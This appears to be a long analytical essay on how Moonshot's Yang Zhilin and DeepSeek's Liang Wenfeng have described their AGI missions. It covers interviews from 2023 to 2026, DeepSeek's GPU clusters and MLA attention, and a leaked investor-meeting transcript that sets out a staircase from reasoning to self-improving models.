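He insisted that the context be "lossless". A long context is useful only if the model can recover small details from it, reason about them and follow instructions, and a large number, though easy to advertise, does not guarantee this. Early users gave Kimi 50 CVs at once and asked it to pick out suitable candidates, a use Moonshot had not thought to test before the launch.

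The weakness of this plan is that a model with a long context can consult a user's old corrections, but it may not improve at the underlying skill because its parameters don't change. Yang was betting that the difference between reading corrections and learning from them would not matter for most purposes. In November 2024 he put reasoning first instead, saying that it sets the upper limit of what AI can do.

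Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, have since made long context important again. Kimi K2 can make two or three hundred tool calls in one task, according to ChinaTalk's account of the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, and it has to keep track of the results. Yang told the summit that transformers beat LSTMs mainly on long contexts, and that agents need this strength. He had arrived at long context by thinking about memory and personal assistants, but it has turned out to be at least as useful for long tasks.

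### Unplugging the data cable

Yang asked Overseas Unicorn to imagine AI as a black box with two inputs, a power cable and a data cable, and intelligence as the output. But data is limited, because people have written only so much text, and their judgements about which answers are better are scarcer still. The next generation of AI would have to "unplug the data cable" and keep producing intelligence with electricity alone.

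The model would do this by producing its own training material. Yang said this was already fairly easy in mathematics and programming. A computer can check whether a program works, so a model can write a thousand programs and learn from those that pass. For problems without a clear test of success, he had some directions to explore but no complete solution.

He expected this to change how companies use computing power. By 2026, he said, a developer might use ten times as much to generate data with a model as to train the model on that data. He called this inference (running a finished model) becoming training. He thought it would also help with the energy problem, because training a large model needs a great deal of electricity in one place, but a company can generate data at many smaller sites.

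If a model improves by studying its own output, people no longer set the upper limit of what it can learn. Yang said in the same interview that after "removing the data", models of the GPT-6 generation and later would be able to improve themselves completely, and that only then could AI exceed people's current abilities. He presented this self-iteration as a way around a shortage of text.

### The two milestones in late 2026

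In the Tencent News interview, Yang named two milestones on the way to AGI. One was a unified world model, a single general and scalable architecture for text, images, video and everything else. The other was AI that keeps improving without human data. He expected both within two to three years (between February 2026 and February 2027), possibly sooner.

Yang wanted a unified world model that would represent everything in one form, much as a computer stores any file as zeros and ones. The model he described has not arrived. At AGI-Next, Tang still listed combining the senses among the things models do badly. Yang's own priorities have changed. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, he named three priorities, which were token efficiency, long context and clusters of agents, according to GMT8 Press' *Yang Zhilin disclosed Kimi's technical route at GTC* (2026).

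Progress has been greater on learning without human data. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to use tools from large amounts of synthetic data and from reinforcement learning. In the 2025 interview, Yang compared a model that only reasons to a brain in a fish tank, cut off from the outside world. An agent can run a program, see that it fails and try something else. It does not need a person to supply the right answer, but it still needs outside information, which now comes from the computer running the program. Yang also warned that programming, the easiest kind of work to check, is only the fingertips of the hand. In 2024 he had already identified the problem of tasks whose results are hard to check, and he had no general method for them.

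Yang returned to the subject on 25 March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing. Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案*, reports that he divided recent AI research into three periods. In the first, models depended on text from the internet and labels from people. In 2025 the emphasis moved to large-scale reinforcement learning. The third period, research led by AI, was now beginning, and he said AI would in future invent its own tasks, decide what to reward and look for new network designs. He also said that making large models essentially meant turning more energy into intelligence, which repeats the black box image from 2024 but mentions only the energy going in.

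But his first priority in that speech was token efficiency, which means getting more intelligence out of a limited stock of existing data. One way to do this is to change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Yang said in 2025 that 30 trillion tokens with an optimizer called Muon were as useful as 60 trillion with the usual one. A company that no longer needed human data would have much less reason to care about this. The second milestone has therefore been partly reached, for work that a computer can check, but pre-training still depends on human data.

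Yang also predicted in 2024 that there would be "some degree of AGI" within three years, with AI able to do many of the things people were doing then, perhaps better. The prediction has held up well, though its standard was lenient. In November 2024 he still described AGI as in its early stages, but by 2025 he could point to mathematics and programming contests in which models beat 99% of people.

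### AGI and the product as two goals

Overseas Unicorn asked Yang whether a company like his should pitch investors on AGI or on a hugely popular app. He answered that both were "goals in themselves" and that neither was a means to the other. Yang meant that Moonshot would fail at half its purpose if it built AGI and nobody used it. Other laboratories have treated a chatbot as a by-product of research, useful for raising money or showing what a model can do, and could close it without changing their purpose.

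He also had a technical reason to care about users. Midjourney, an image generator, had improved by learning which pictures its users preferred, and Yang thought language models would eventually improve the same way. In 2024 they did not, because each new model was so much better than the last that data from the old one was of little use. Once that progress slowed, the company with the most users would have an advantage that others could not buy. A company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI.

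This makes the product sound like a means after all. Eight days later he told Tencent News that applications were both a means of achieving AGI and the purpose of achieving it. The two statements are compatible, since a person can value something for its own sake and also find it useful. But they give no guidance on what to do when applications and AGI compete for money or staff.

In November 2024, when Kimi had 36 million monthly users, Yang said that the company's main task was to keep users coming back. He saw no conflict with research, because he thought retention mostly reflected how good the technology was. Then DeepSeek's advances in early 2025 drew investors' attention back to the quality of models. According to Caixin Global, Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and concentrated on K2. Yang's claim that the product is an end in itself seems sincere, but he put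 research first when he had to choose.

### From closed models to open weights

In February 2024 Yang told Tencent News that open-source AI was behind closed AI and showed no sign of catching up. Traditional open-source software improves because many people contribute to it, he said, but only a few organisations were developing large models, and outsiders often lacked the computing power to test their ideas. He expected talent and money to gather at the closed companies, whose models would "definitely be better". He thought a company with a leading model would probably be unwise to make it open source. Companies that had fallen behind might do so, or might release small models to disrupt the market.

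Moonshot then became one of the best-known publishers of open weights. It released Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, in July 2025, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, in July 2026. Each was the largest open-weight model at the time, according to Caixin Global.

In China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*, an interview given at the Zhongguancun Forum in the spring of 2026, Yang said that open models could dominate if they became about as capable as closed ones, because many more developers and distributors would build on them. He said the scarce resource would then be "token factories", the computing centres that run the models. Some evidence supports the first claim. Li reports that the American company Cursor acknowledged building its latest programming model on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in January, and that the internet company Cloudflare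 was using it for a new business.

The later argument does not quite contradict the earlier one. In 2024 Yang was comparing the quality of models, and in 2026 he was describing what would happen if the difference in quality disappeared. But Tang said at AGI-Next that the gap between Chinese and American models might be widening, because the Americans kept most of their best work closed. Moonshot's choice also fits Yang's earlier reasoning. He had said that companies behind the leader have a reason to open their models, and in 2025 Moonshot was behind OpenAI and had just lost much of its standing in China to DeepSeek.

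AI Proem mentions a more idealistic motive. In its paraphrase of the podcast, Yang worries that a few people could end up controlling AI and thinks open source would help prevent this. The podcast was more than a year old when AI Proem described it in August 2025, so he may have held this view while he still expected closed models to stay ahead. The two views are compatible. But he did not publish a frontier model in 2024, so the change in Moonshot's position probably mattered more.

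### *The Beginning of Infinity*

Yang told Tencent News in 2024 that running Moonshot was like driving towards a range of snow-covered mountains without knowing what was inside. In the 2025 interview he said that the mountain perhaps had no end, and that he hoped it didn't. He had been reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, a 2011 book by the British physicist David Deutsch.

Deutsch argues that human knowledge can grow without limit. For most of history, societies changed little because they had no good way to correct their ideas. The scientific revolution gave them one, and since then every solved problem has led to new and better problems. Deutsch proposes carving two sentences in stone, "Problems are inevitable" and "Problems are soluble." Yang repeated both and applied them to his own work, where overcoming one limit of reinforcement learning had only uncovered the next.

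This changed how he talked about AGI. "AGI may be a direction", he said, rather than a step that people climb overnight. Models pass human ability in one field after another, so there may never be a day on which AGI arrives. He compared AI with the steam engine, which engineers developed fairly quickly but which took about a century to transform the economy. In 2024 he had recommended working backwards from the end goal, and had set a deadline for his two milestones. Treating AGI as a direction makes Moonshot less likely to miss its target, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the company is succeeding.

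Yang seems to have adopted Deutsch's optimism but not his theory of knowledge. Deutsch thinks knowledge comes from guessing at explanations and criticising them, not from extrapolating patterns in observations, and he doubted that the AI of the time would lead to a mind that could do this. This view is awkward for someone who came to AGI through next-token prediction. Agents that try something, see it fail and try again are perhaps closer to what Deutsch had in mind, though Yang did not claim this in the passages The AI Corner quotes.

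On the present evidence, the book does not explain why Yang founded Moonshot either. He talked about it in 2025, two years after founding the company, and it does not come up in either interview from February 2024. He did find better words in it for a feeling he already had. In 2024 he said he believed AGI could help human civilisation reach its next stage, and later that year that achieving it would be a great outcome, whoever did it.

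At AGI-Next, Yang combined this optimism with an interest in what he called taste. He said that building a model is "essentially creating a worldview", according to Global Neighbours' *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*. He expected models to develop distinct characters, because a designer's agent and a musician's agent would behave very differently. He argued that intelligence, unlike electricity, is not the same whoever supplies it. In 2024 he had told Overseas Unicorn that in 50 years AGI would be like electricity in this respect. The newer view is more convenient for a company that has to persuade customers to choose its model over a cheaper one.

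Yang ended the talk with a reason to keep building AGI. He said that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people could not let fear stop progress. ChinaTalk reports that he was quoting from a conversation with Kimi, a model trained by his own company, though he evidently agreed with the answer.

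## Liang Wenfeng's two interviews of 2023 and 2024: AGI out of curiosity

Liang Wenfeng has explained himself in public far less often than Yang. High-Flyer first stated his ambition in its April 2023 announcement, which included a motto that the fund credited to the French film director François Truffaut, "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere." The translator of Yu's interviews with Liang could not confirm that Truffaut said it.

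The fund probably used the English abbreviation "AGI". *量化巨头发力AI研究* (Wang, 2023), a China Securities Journal report, uses it and adds 通用人工智能 in brackets for readers who might not know it. An unnamed source at High-Flyer told Xu that the fund cared about "long-term social value".

DeepSeek later put its aim into a slogan: "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Answer the essential question with long-termism." The slogan appears on its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, where DeepSeek also describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality." That description is about building AGI, while the slogan, like the 2023 announcement, is about understanding it. In Chinese business, long-termism usually means patience with investments that take years to pay off. It is not necessarily a reference to longtermism, the view in moral philosophy that the far future matters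 enormously. ChinaTalk noted that the slogan doesn't mention safety.

### "We're going to do AGI"

The Chinese outlet Waves (暗涌) published its first interview with Liang on 23 May 2023. According to the interviewer, Yu (于), Liang had not given a public interview in more than ten years in business. She asked why a quantitative fund, which trades using computer models, would want to develop a large model. He said AGI was probably one of the hardest things to do next, so for his team the question was how to do it, not why.

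She then asked whether he meant a general model or one for a field such as finance. The English version of his answer begins "We're going to do AGI." In Chinese he said 我们要做的是通用人工智能，也就是AGI, adding "that is, AGI" after the Chinese term, so he did not mean just general-purpose software. A little later he described AGI as 类人的人工智能, "human-like artificial intelligence", the closest he came to a definition in either interview. The definition is loose, because a machine could think like a person without matching people at every task.

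Liang called the work "research and exploration" and said that curiosity drove it. He said a company that only wanted to reproduce an existing model could do so cheaply, by starting from published papers and code and training it a few times. Research requires many experiments and comparisons, so it needs more computing power and better people. He planned to reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and also to study what nobody outside OpenAI understood about it. He admitted that he could probably find no commercial reason for this, because basic research brings a poor return.

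Curiosity was one reason, but Liang also wanted large models to be affordable even for small apps, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. In the second interview, in July 2024, he also said that the most talented people want to solve the hardest problems, and that DeepSeek attracted them by working on such problems. An AGI mission therefore helps a company recruit, even if the company never reaches AGI.

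### Is thinking a language process?

In the 2023 interview, Liang offered a conjecture about why language models might lead to AGI. He said the essence of human intelligence may be language, and human thought may be a language process. In the English version, he says "You think you're thinking," but you may really be weaving language in your head. If so, human-like AI could arise from a large language model. He worded this cautiously, using 可能 ("may" or "perhaps") four times in three sentences. When 于 asked what excited him most about the project, he said finding out whether the conjecture was true.

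Liang bases his argument for language models on how people think, while Yang bases his on prediction. Liang's argument is bolder because it could fail if people turn out not to think in language.

Liang did not say how he would test the conjecture. Studies of severe aphasia cast doubt on its claim about people. Neurologists have described patients who lost most of their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic or play chess. Liang could answer that these patients think in an inner code that resembles a language, but then it is less clear that a model could learn this code from written text.

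Whether language is enough for AGI in machines does not depend on how people think. The cleanest test would be to train a model on text alone and compare it with people on tasks they normally learn by seeing and moving, such as judging whether a pile of boxes will fall over. Language would be enough if the model matched people on the full range of such tasks, but not if larger and larger text models kept failing and training on images fixed the failures. DeepSeek was unlikely to run a test this clean, because Liang said in the same interview that models with vision would follow the language models.

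Later models that write out their reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek's R1, are better at mathematics than models that answer at once. This shows that language is a good tool for reasoning, which is a weaker claim than Liang's conjecture. Writing also helps people do long division, but that doesn't mean arithmetic consists of writing.

### From one graphics card to 10,000

When Liang gave the first interview, High-Flyer already had more computing power than most companies that wanted to train a large model. Neural networks run on graphics cards (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Liang told Yu that the fund's stock of GPUs had grown step by step.

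| Date | Cards, according to Liang | What High-Flyer did with them |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | No details |
| 2015 | 100 | Kept them in an outside data centre |
| 2019 | 1,000 | Built its first cluster, Firefly I, with 1,100 cards for almost 200 million yuan |
| 2021 | About 10,000 | Built Firefly II, with Nvidia A100 cards, for 1 billion yuan |

Baptista writes that the first cluster began operating in 2020 and also consisted of A100s. Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020, so any cards that High-Flyer had in 2019 must have been older ones. The second cluster matters more because High-Flyer completed it about a year before the United States banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022.

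Liang said that people suspected a hidden business logic behind these purchases, but that the main motive was curiosity about the limits of what AI can do. He compared the cards to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and people at home are eager to play.

He named two events that had formed this view. The first was AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised images with far fewer errors than other programs. He said ChatGPT had shocked outsiders, but for people in the field the new era had begun with AlexNet. Techniques kept changing after that, he said, but progress always came from the same combination of models, data and computing power. The second was GPT-3 in 2020, which he said made it clear that AI would need a lot of computing power. When High-Flyer invested in Firefly II in 2021, most people still could not understand why.

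Liang said that a few cards would have been enough for trading alone, but High-Flyer describes on its website a shortage of computing power in its trading business. It made its first trade based on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, on 21 October 2016, using GPUs. By the end of 2017 it was using AI in almost all its strategies and could no longer train the models it wanted on single machines, so trading may well explain the first thousand cards.

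Trading explains 10,000 GPUs much less well. High-Flyer's *开始使用 hfai* (2022), published seven months before ChatGPT, invited readers to apply for accounts on Firefly II and train their own networks. Its example code was for ResNet, a network that recognises images. A fund that needed the whole cluster for trading is unlikely to have offered it to others.

It is less certain that GPT-3 shaped the cluster. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek paper that Liang co-wrote, explains that the engineers chose the hardware after noticing that popular models such as ResNet, and BERT for text, had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. A model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion, has to run across many cards that constantly exchange results. High-Flyer chose a cheaper version of the A100 with slower connections. Its servers cost about 60% as much as Nvidia's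 own and delivered about 83% of the performance.

The engineers did leave room for direct links between pairs of cards, and added them when large language models arrived. An and colleagues write that this happened "as expected", but they were writing in 2024, with hindsight. GPT-3 may have convinced Liang that computing power would matter more and more. But High-Flyer did not design the cluster mainly to train a model like GPT-3, so its purchase is weak evidence that he already had an AGI mission in 2021.

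A business partner who knew Liang before he was famous told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Lazarus, that Liang talked about building a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models". The partner said Liang could not explain his vision beyond saying that he wanted to build the cluster and that it would change the game. Liang seems to have been serious about the ambition before he had a clear account of its purpose.

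Lazarus also gives a less flattering reason for the 2023 announcement, writing that High-Flyer turned to AGI under regulatory pressure and in line with China's growing interest in advanced AI. This could explain the timing, but not why the fund had spent a billion yuan on chips two years earlier. Liang had his own test for telling believers in AI from speculators: believers were there before the excitement and will be there after it, and they buy cards in bulk instead of renting them briefly. High-Flyer passes this test, but Liang already owned the cards when he chose it.

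### Did Liang say that he had no "missions"?

In the English version of the first interview, Liang says, "We don't have KPIs and we don't have so-called 'missions'." KPIs, or key performance indicators, are the targets by which a company judges its staff. The sentence seems to contradict everything else Liang said about AGI, because a reader could take it to mean that he rejected the idea of a company mission.

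When Liang said 我们没有 KPI，也没有所谓的任务, he was rejecting sales quotas, not the AGI mission. The word 任务 (renwu) can mean a military mission, but in an office it usually means a task or a quota. The usual word for a company's mission, or purpose, is 使命 (shiming). The context also favours "tasks", because Liang was talking about two salespeople at High-Flyer who achieved nothing in their first year, and the next question was how he assessed staff. In the 2024 interview, Yu used the same word when she remarked that High-Flyer rarely handed down goals or 任务 from above, and both English versions translate it there as "tasks". In Gelonghui's version of the unconfirmed investor transcript, Liang also contrasts KPIs with a vision that holds the company together.

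The same English version gets sums of money wrong. It puts the cost of entering the large-model business at 50 million yuan, but the Chinese text gives 50 million US dollars, about seven times as much. It also suggests that companies worth less than a billion yuan would struggle to keep up, while the Chinese text puts the threshold at ten billion dollars. These figures come from Yu's introduction, not from Liang, but the errors make his project look far cheaper than it was.

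### AGI as a reason to redesign the model

Waves published its second interview on 17 July 2024, two months after DeepSeek released its model V2. DeepSeek charged one yuan per million tokens to run V2, which Yu put at about one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Competitors cut their prices, and Yu began by asking Liang about the price war. He said he had not meant to start one. Costs had fallen while DeepSeek was exploring the structure of its next model, he said, and it had set the price slightly above cost.

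She then asked why DeepSeek had changed the model's structure when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. Liang answered that copying Llama was reasonable for a company that wanted to make applications. "But our destination is AGI," he said, in ChinaTalk's translation, adding that this required finding new structures that would produce stronger models with limited resources.

DeepSeek's best-known new structure is multi-head latent attention (MLA). To choose the next token, a transformer compares the current position in a text with all the tokens before it, a process called attention. To avoid repeating calculations at every step, the program stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which contains the information the token contributes. In standard multi-head attention, many "heads" make this comparison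 in parallel, each with its own keys and values, so the store becomes very large when the text is long.

MLA compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one much shorter list for each token. The program stores only this list and recovers from it what each head needs. According to 于, this reduces memory use to between 5% and 13% of what standard attention uses. Her figure must refer to the stored keys and values, because the model's parameters also take up memory. At that rate, the same memory can hold the keys and values for roughly 8 to 20 times as much text.

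Liang connected this kind of saving with AGI through a rough estimate of how far China was behind. He thought the best Chinese models needed twice as much computing power as the best foreign ones because of their structure and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from their data, for a fourfold gap in total. He said DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. If a company cannot buy more chips, halving the computation a model needs is as useful as doubling the number of chips.

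The argument is sound, but a company that only wanted to sell cheap chatbots could use it too. DeepSeek's way of working is better evidence of an interest in research. MLA began when a young researcher reviewed how attention had changed and had an idea for an alternative. DeepSeek gave him a team, which needed several months to make the idea work. A company interested only in applications could have waited for somebody else to publish the next improvement, as Yu says most of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors were content to do.

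### Three bets and a loose timetable

When Yu asked about DeepSeek's route to AGI, Liang said that even people inside the company did not agree on one, but it had bet on three directions.

The first was mathematics and computer code, which he called a natural testing ground for AGI. He compared them to the board game Go, which also has fixed rules and results that a program can check. A model might therefore reach a high level of intelligence by teaching itself. Yang had made much the same point about checkable problems five months earlier. The bet showed early results later in 2024, when ChinaTalk reported that an early version of R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several tests of reasoning.

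The second bet was multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound and other media as well as text. In one English version, Liang says that multimodality and learning in the real human world are "also necessary for AGI". But the Chinese includes 可能 ("might"), and ChinaTalk correctly translates the claim as saying they "might also be a requirement". Liang therefore left open whether they are necessary. If they are, language alone cannot produce AGI, and the 2023 conjecture is wrong.

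The third bet was natural language itself, which Liang did not elaborate on. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page shows work in all three directions, including a mathematics model and several that process images. But the page lists V4-Pro, the largest recent model there, under text generation. DeepSeek still seems to rely mostly on language, as Liang did in 2023.

Liang was confident that AGI was possible but vague about when it would arrive. He said it could take two, five or ten years, but would in any case come "in our lifetimes". Counting from the interview, that means 2026, 2029 or 2034. The last date is close to the one in Tang's ten-year plan, and the first is earlier than Yang's estimate of three years for "some degree of AGI". Liang didn't say which date he thought most likely or what would count as AGI. He was about 39 at the time, so "in our lifetimes" could mean the 2060s.

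### Leaving applications to others

Unlike Yang, who treats the product as an end in itself, Liang wanted to leave products to other companies. In 2023 he said that DeepSeek would not make applications or models for particular industries. In 2024 he explained more fully that AI was in a period of rapid technical innovation and that the boom in applications had not yet come. He imagined a long chain of specialised companies, in which DeepSeek would supply the basic models and others would build services for businesses and consumers.

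He told 于 that selling access to models through the cloud was not DeepSeek's main goal either. ChinaTalk's translation has him continue, "Our ultimate goal is still to achieve AGI", but the translator added the word "ultimate". He said 我们的目标还是去实现AGI, "our goal is still to achieve AGI", which makes AGI the present aim rather than something to reach after other business is done.

Liang never ruled out applications entirely. In 2023 he said DeepSeek would not design them too early, and in 2024 that nothing prevented it from making them if necessary, as long as research came first. By January 2025 the company's own chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store, as Lazarus reported. But an unnamed source close to the company said in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) that it was in no hurry to raise money or start new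 commercial activities, and that Liang was concentrating on AGI. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he later admitted that the company had once considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them, but kept them because the users were so loyal.

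## Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting of May 2026: the mission explained to people with money

In the spring of 2026 DeepSeek sought money from outside investors for the first time, and Liang had to explain why they should pay for research with no particular product in mind. He did so in May, in an online meeting of nearly four hours. The leaked transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, contains his fullest account of the AGI mission since the interview of July 2024. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), published on 18 June, before the leak, gives some support to the transcript's general message. It reported that Liang had repeatedly stressed the pursuit of AGI to investors in May.

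### How the meeting became public

According to the transcript, the moderator warned the investors that Liang had told them sensitive things, and asked them not to pass on figures or share screen recordings. Somebody passed on a PDF of the transcript, and by the morning of 23 July 虎嗅网 had published the full text. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes viral posts about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's distance from the United States.

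Within days DeepSeek orally told some prospective investors that it was suspending its second funding round, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report. ChinaTalk describes Liang as "reportedly so furious" that he stopped the round himself. 中财网, a Chinese financial site, adds that he ordered a review of how the company discloses information and talks to investors. These accounts all rest on unnamed sources. The talks had resumed by 5 August, according to 杨's *报道称DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* (2026), which cites the magazine Caijing. In November IT之家 found the new shareholders in the company register, with Liang still in control.

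The version that Gelonghui published labels each speaker, but the original PDF did not, so somebody must have worked out afterwards who was talking. This hardly matters for Liang's long opening talk, but it matters more for the short exchanges at the end.

### The staircase

In the transcript, Liang describes progress towards AGI as a staircase (阶梯), because each step depends on the ones below it. Agents need chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and that reasoning needs a language model.

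| Step | When, according to the transcript | What AI can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning | 2025 | Solve harder problems by thinking first |
| Agents | 2026 | Carry out longer tasks with tools |
| Continual learning | Next | Learn on the job, as an employee does |
| Self-iteration | After that | Develop its own next version |
| Embodied intelligence | Last | Do housework and care for old people, as a robot |

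Each step also has a limit. Liang says chain-of-thought reasoning took models past the best people in olympiad mathematics and programming but did not get them to AGI. He expects that agents will solve every problem they can and still be unable to replace an employee.

Liang thinks AI systems lack continual learning. He says AI already outperforms people when given a clear problem, full instructions and the complete context, but nobody can provide all that at work. A new employee spends two months getting to know the company, and after that the boss only has to say "fetch Xiao Wang". The boss would have to tell an AI system who Wang is, what his job is, where to find him and what to watch out for. Yang's bet on long context helps only a little here, because colleagues know many things they have never written down.

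Liang told the investors that nobody had found a method of continual learning that really works, and that DeepSeek's own promising ideas had not worked yet either. He was sure the problem could be solved, but did not say why. One well-known difficulty is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. In *The Missing Step Between Agents and Continual Learning*, lixinge notes that most readers skipped this part of the roadmap, and argues that an experience teaches something only after reality has confirmed it. Confirmation can be slow outside easily checked work such as programming, and an agent that drafts a business plan may have to wait a year for it.

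DeepSeek did not assign a team to continual learning. In the transcript Liang calls the search 摸奖, which the consultancy Momentum Works translates as "having a lucky dip". The search takes ideas but hardly any chips, and nobody works on it full time. Liang said half of the core researchers were labelling data, which helps models of the present kind. So continual learning came first in his thinking, but most of the organised work went into the step DeepSeek was already on.

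### Why robots come last

Liang chose this order because it saves work. He says each step should require little that is new, and the technology from one step should help build the next. If DeepSeek started with robots, its staff would face what he calls 很苦的活 (bitter work), including collecting huge amounts of data by hand. If a model could first learn continually and then improve itself, it could do most of the robotics work, and Liang says nobody would have to work overtime.

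In a later exchange, the speech recognition or AI editing probably confused 具身智能, "embodied intelligence", with 通用智能, "general intelligence", making the order look stranger than it was. As transcribed, an investor asks why continual learning comes before general intelligence, and Liang replies that building general intelligence by hand would be tiring and poor value. Momentum Works also translates the term as "general intelligence". But the reply repeats what Liang had said about embodied intelligence, and an investor is unlikely to ask whether a company devoted to AGI also plans to work on general intelligence.

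Liang still thinks the company will end up in robotics. He says ordinary people do not need a computer to eat, dress, travel and enjoy themselves, so AI must act in the physical world if it is to relieve them of work. In mid-November 2026 DeepSeek began hiring for embodied AI, according to Chinese media reports summarised by the Taiwanese site 鉅亨網. The hiring fits poorly with his hope of leaving robotics to the model, but it does not prove that he changed the order of his steps, because a company can prepare for a late step years ahead.

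### No critical point, but not a straight line

According to the transcript, a model that learns continually could do everything people can do, including the research for its own successor. Liang calls this stage the singularity (奇点), but says he uses the word out of habit, because "prophets" long ago expected one. He expects a long, gradual process. When an investor asked whether that meant there was no critical point, he agreed, but added that progress would be non-linear, because AI can speed up research on AI.

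Whether progress can accelerate like this and stay gradual depends on the numbers. Suppose DeepSeek needs ten months to develop a model, and each model cuts the time for the next by a fifth. The versions take 10 months, then 8, then 6.4, and the total never exceeds 50 months, however many versions follow:

10 + 8 + 6.4 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50

Endless improvement in about four years would be a singularity in the strict sense. Liang's gradual version requires the savings to shrink at some point, either because the problems get harder or because something other than research limits progress. He gives no such reason in this exchange, but elsewhere in the transcript he says the real gap between China and the United States is in computing power, and faster research does not help much without the chips to train the next model.

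Liang also defines AGI in terms of self-iteration. Leaving robots aside, he says, DeepSeek hopes AGI can help it develop the next version of the model. In 2023 he had spoken of "human-like" AI, which is hard to measure. Under the new definition, DeepSeek can judge progress by how much of the development work its models are doing.

### Useful to DeepSeek first

This definition explains why Liang, though he is asking for investment, says in the transcript that the next model should be useful first to DeepSeek and only then to everybody else. A model that helps the researchers will help them build its successor sooner, and he calls this the fastest way to AGI. He admits that the idea is "a bit strange", but says that many people in the company think this way. He also says that, for now, AI does this work only together with people.

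The rule affects what DeepSeek works on. Liang puts coding agents first, and agents for finance or medicine well behind them. He treats hallucination, when a model makes things up, as a product problem that DeepSeek will fix without hurrying. TechNode observes that coding agents would improve both the company's products and its research. Many customers also write software, so for now DeepSeek gives up little by following the rule.

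The rule could do more harm later, because AI researchers are unusual users and a model that suits them may be poor at work that none of them does. Liang would presumably answer that a model that learns continually can pick up the other jobs afterwards, so the rule depends on his guess about continual learning being right. One investor asked whether research taste would still matter once AI improves itself, and Liang replied that AI's taste and intuition were already fine and that it lacked only continual learning. Yang, who often talks about taste, would probably disagree.

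### What changed after 2024

Liang named multimodality as one of his three bets in the interview of July 2024, but in the transcript of the investor meeting he calls it a component (组件), like web search. He says that DeepSeek is working on it and that later versions of its V4 model will handle images and other media directly, because consumers want this. In his view, though, lacking it only prevents a model from doing some tasks and does not make the training method less valid. He places video generation, 3D and, for now, world models (which simulate how an environment behaves) outside what he calls the main line, though he concedes that video is a good business.

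This moves him closer to his 2023 conjecture that thought is a language process, but he does not fully commit to it. When an investor suggested that scaling up language models would be enough to reach AGI, Liang said only that he had not seen a ceiling.

In 2024 Liang said that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but at the meeting he gave no date. When somebody asked in the chat window how much longer it would take, he replied, according to the transcript, that Chinese companies could match foreign models of the present kind within a year or two, perhaps in 2026. He said that this would not be AGI, which must at least be able to learn continually. The staircase is still easier to test than the old range of years, because its order would be wrong if robots became good domestic workers before any model could learn on the job.

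### The argument from restraint

Liang repeats 克制 (kezhi), restraint, more insistently than any other word, and Feng also puts it at the centre of the leaked remarks. AI might one day account for 10% of the world's GDP, Liang says, and no company could keep that much for itself. He argues that a company that wants 5% of GDP will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until a company earns too little to survive. He thinks the greedier company loses even before anyone has earned the money, because its ambition alone creates opponents. A company should therefore find a mechanism that limits its own gains, and Liang says this restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI.

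He applies this to users too. When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular early in 2025, the company could have spent heavily to keep the new users and become the next ByteDance or Tencent. Liang compares such opportunities to sesame seeds, and AGI to a watermelon further along the road. DeepSeek takes the opportunities within reach but does not pause its pursuit of AGI for them.

The part about competition is ordinary economics. If products are interchangeable and rivals can enter the market, they undercut each other until prices are close to costs. But this only happens if customers are willing to switch. The kuber.studio blog post *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog* objects that Apple has earned the highest margins in consumer hardware for two decades because an iPhone is a habit and comes with an ecosystem. The post also finds Liang's hopes for continual learning ironic,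 because a model that had spent two months learning how a company works would be as hard to replace as a good employee, and its supplier could charge more for it. Open weights would weaken the supplier's power to raise prices if customers could keep the trained copy, but Liang does not discuss this.

He calls the rest an "objective law" and a "view of history" (历史观), which is a fair description. His main evidence that restraint helps produce AGI is DeepSeek's own success. He says nothing else can explain it, since the company started with little money, few chips and a random group of ordinary people. That leaves out High-Flyer, which had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before DeepSeek existed. Good hardware, a patient owner and able engineers would explain much of DeepSeek's success without restraint.

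Liang says that doubling the price of DeepSeek's models would nearly double its revenue, because customers would go on using almost as much. A company short of computing power could spend the extra revenue on chips, but Liang would reply that DeepSeek cannot buy enough of them at a reasonable price anyway. As long as this is true, low prices do little harm to its research. If chips became plentiful, the profit it had given up would mean less computing power for AGI.

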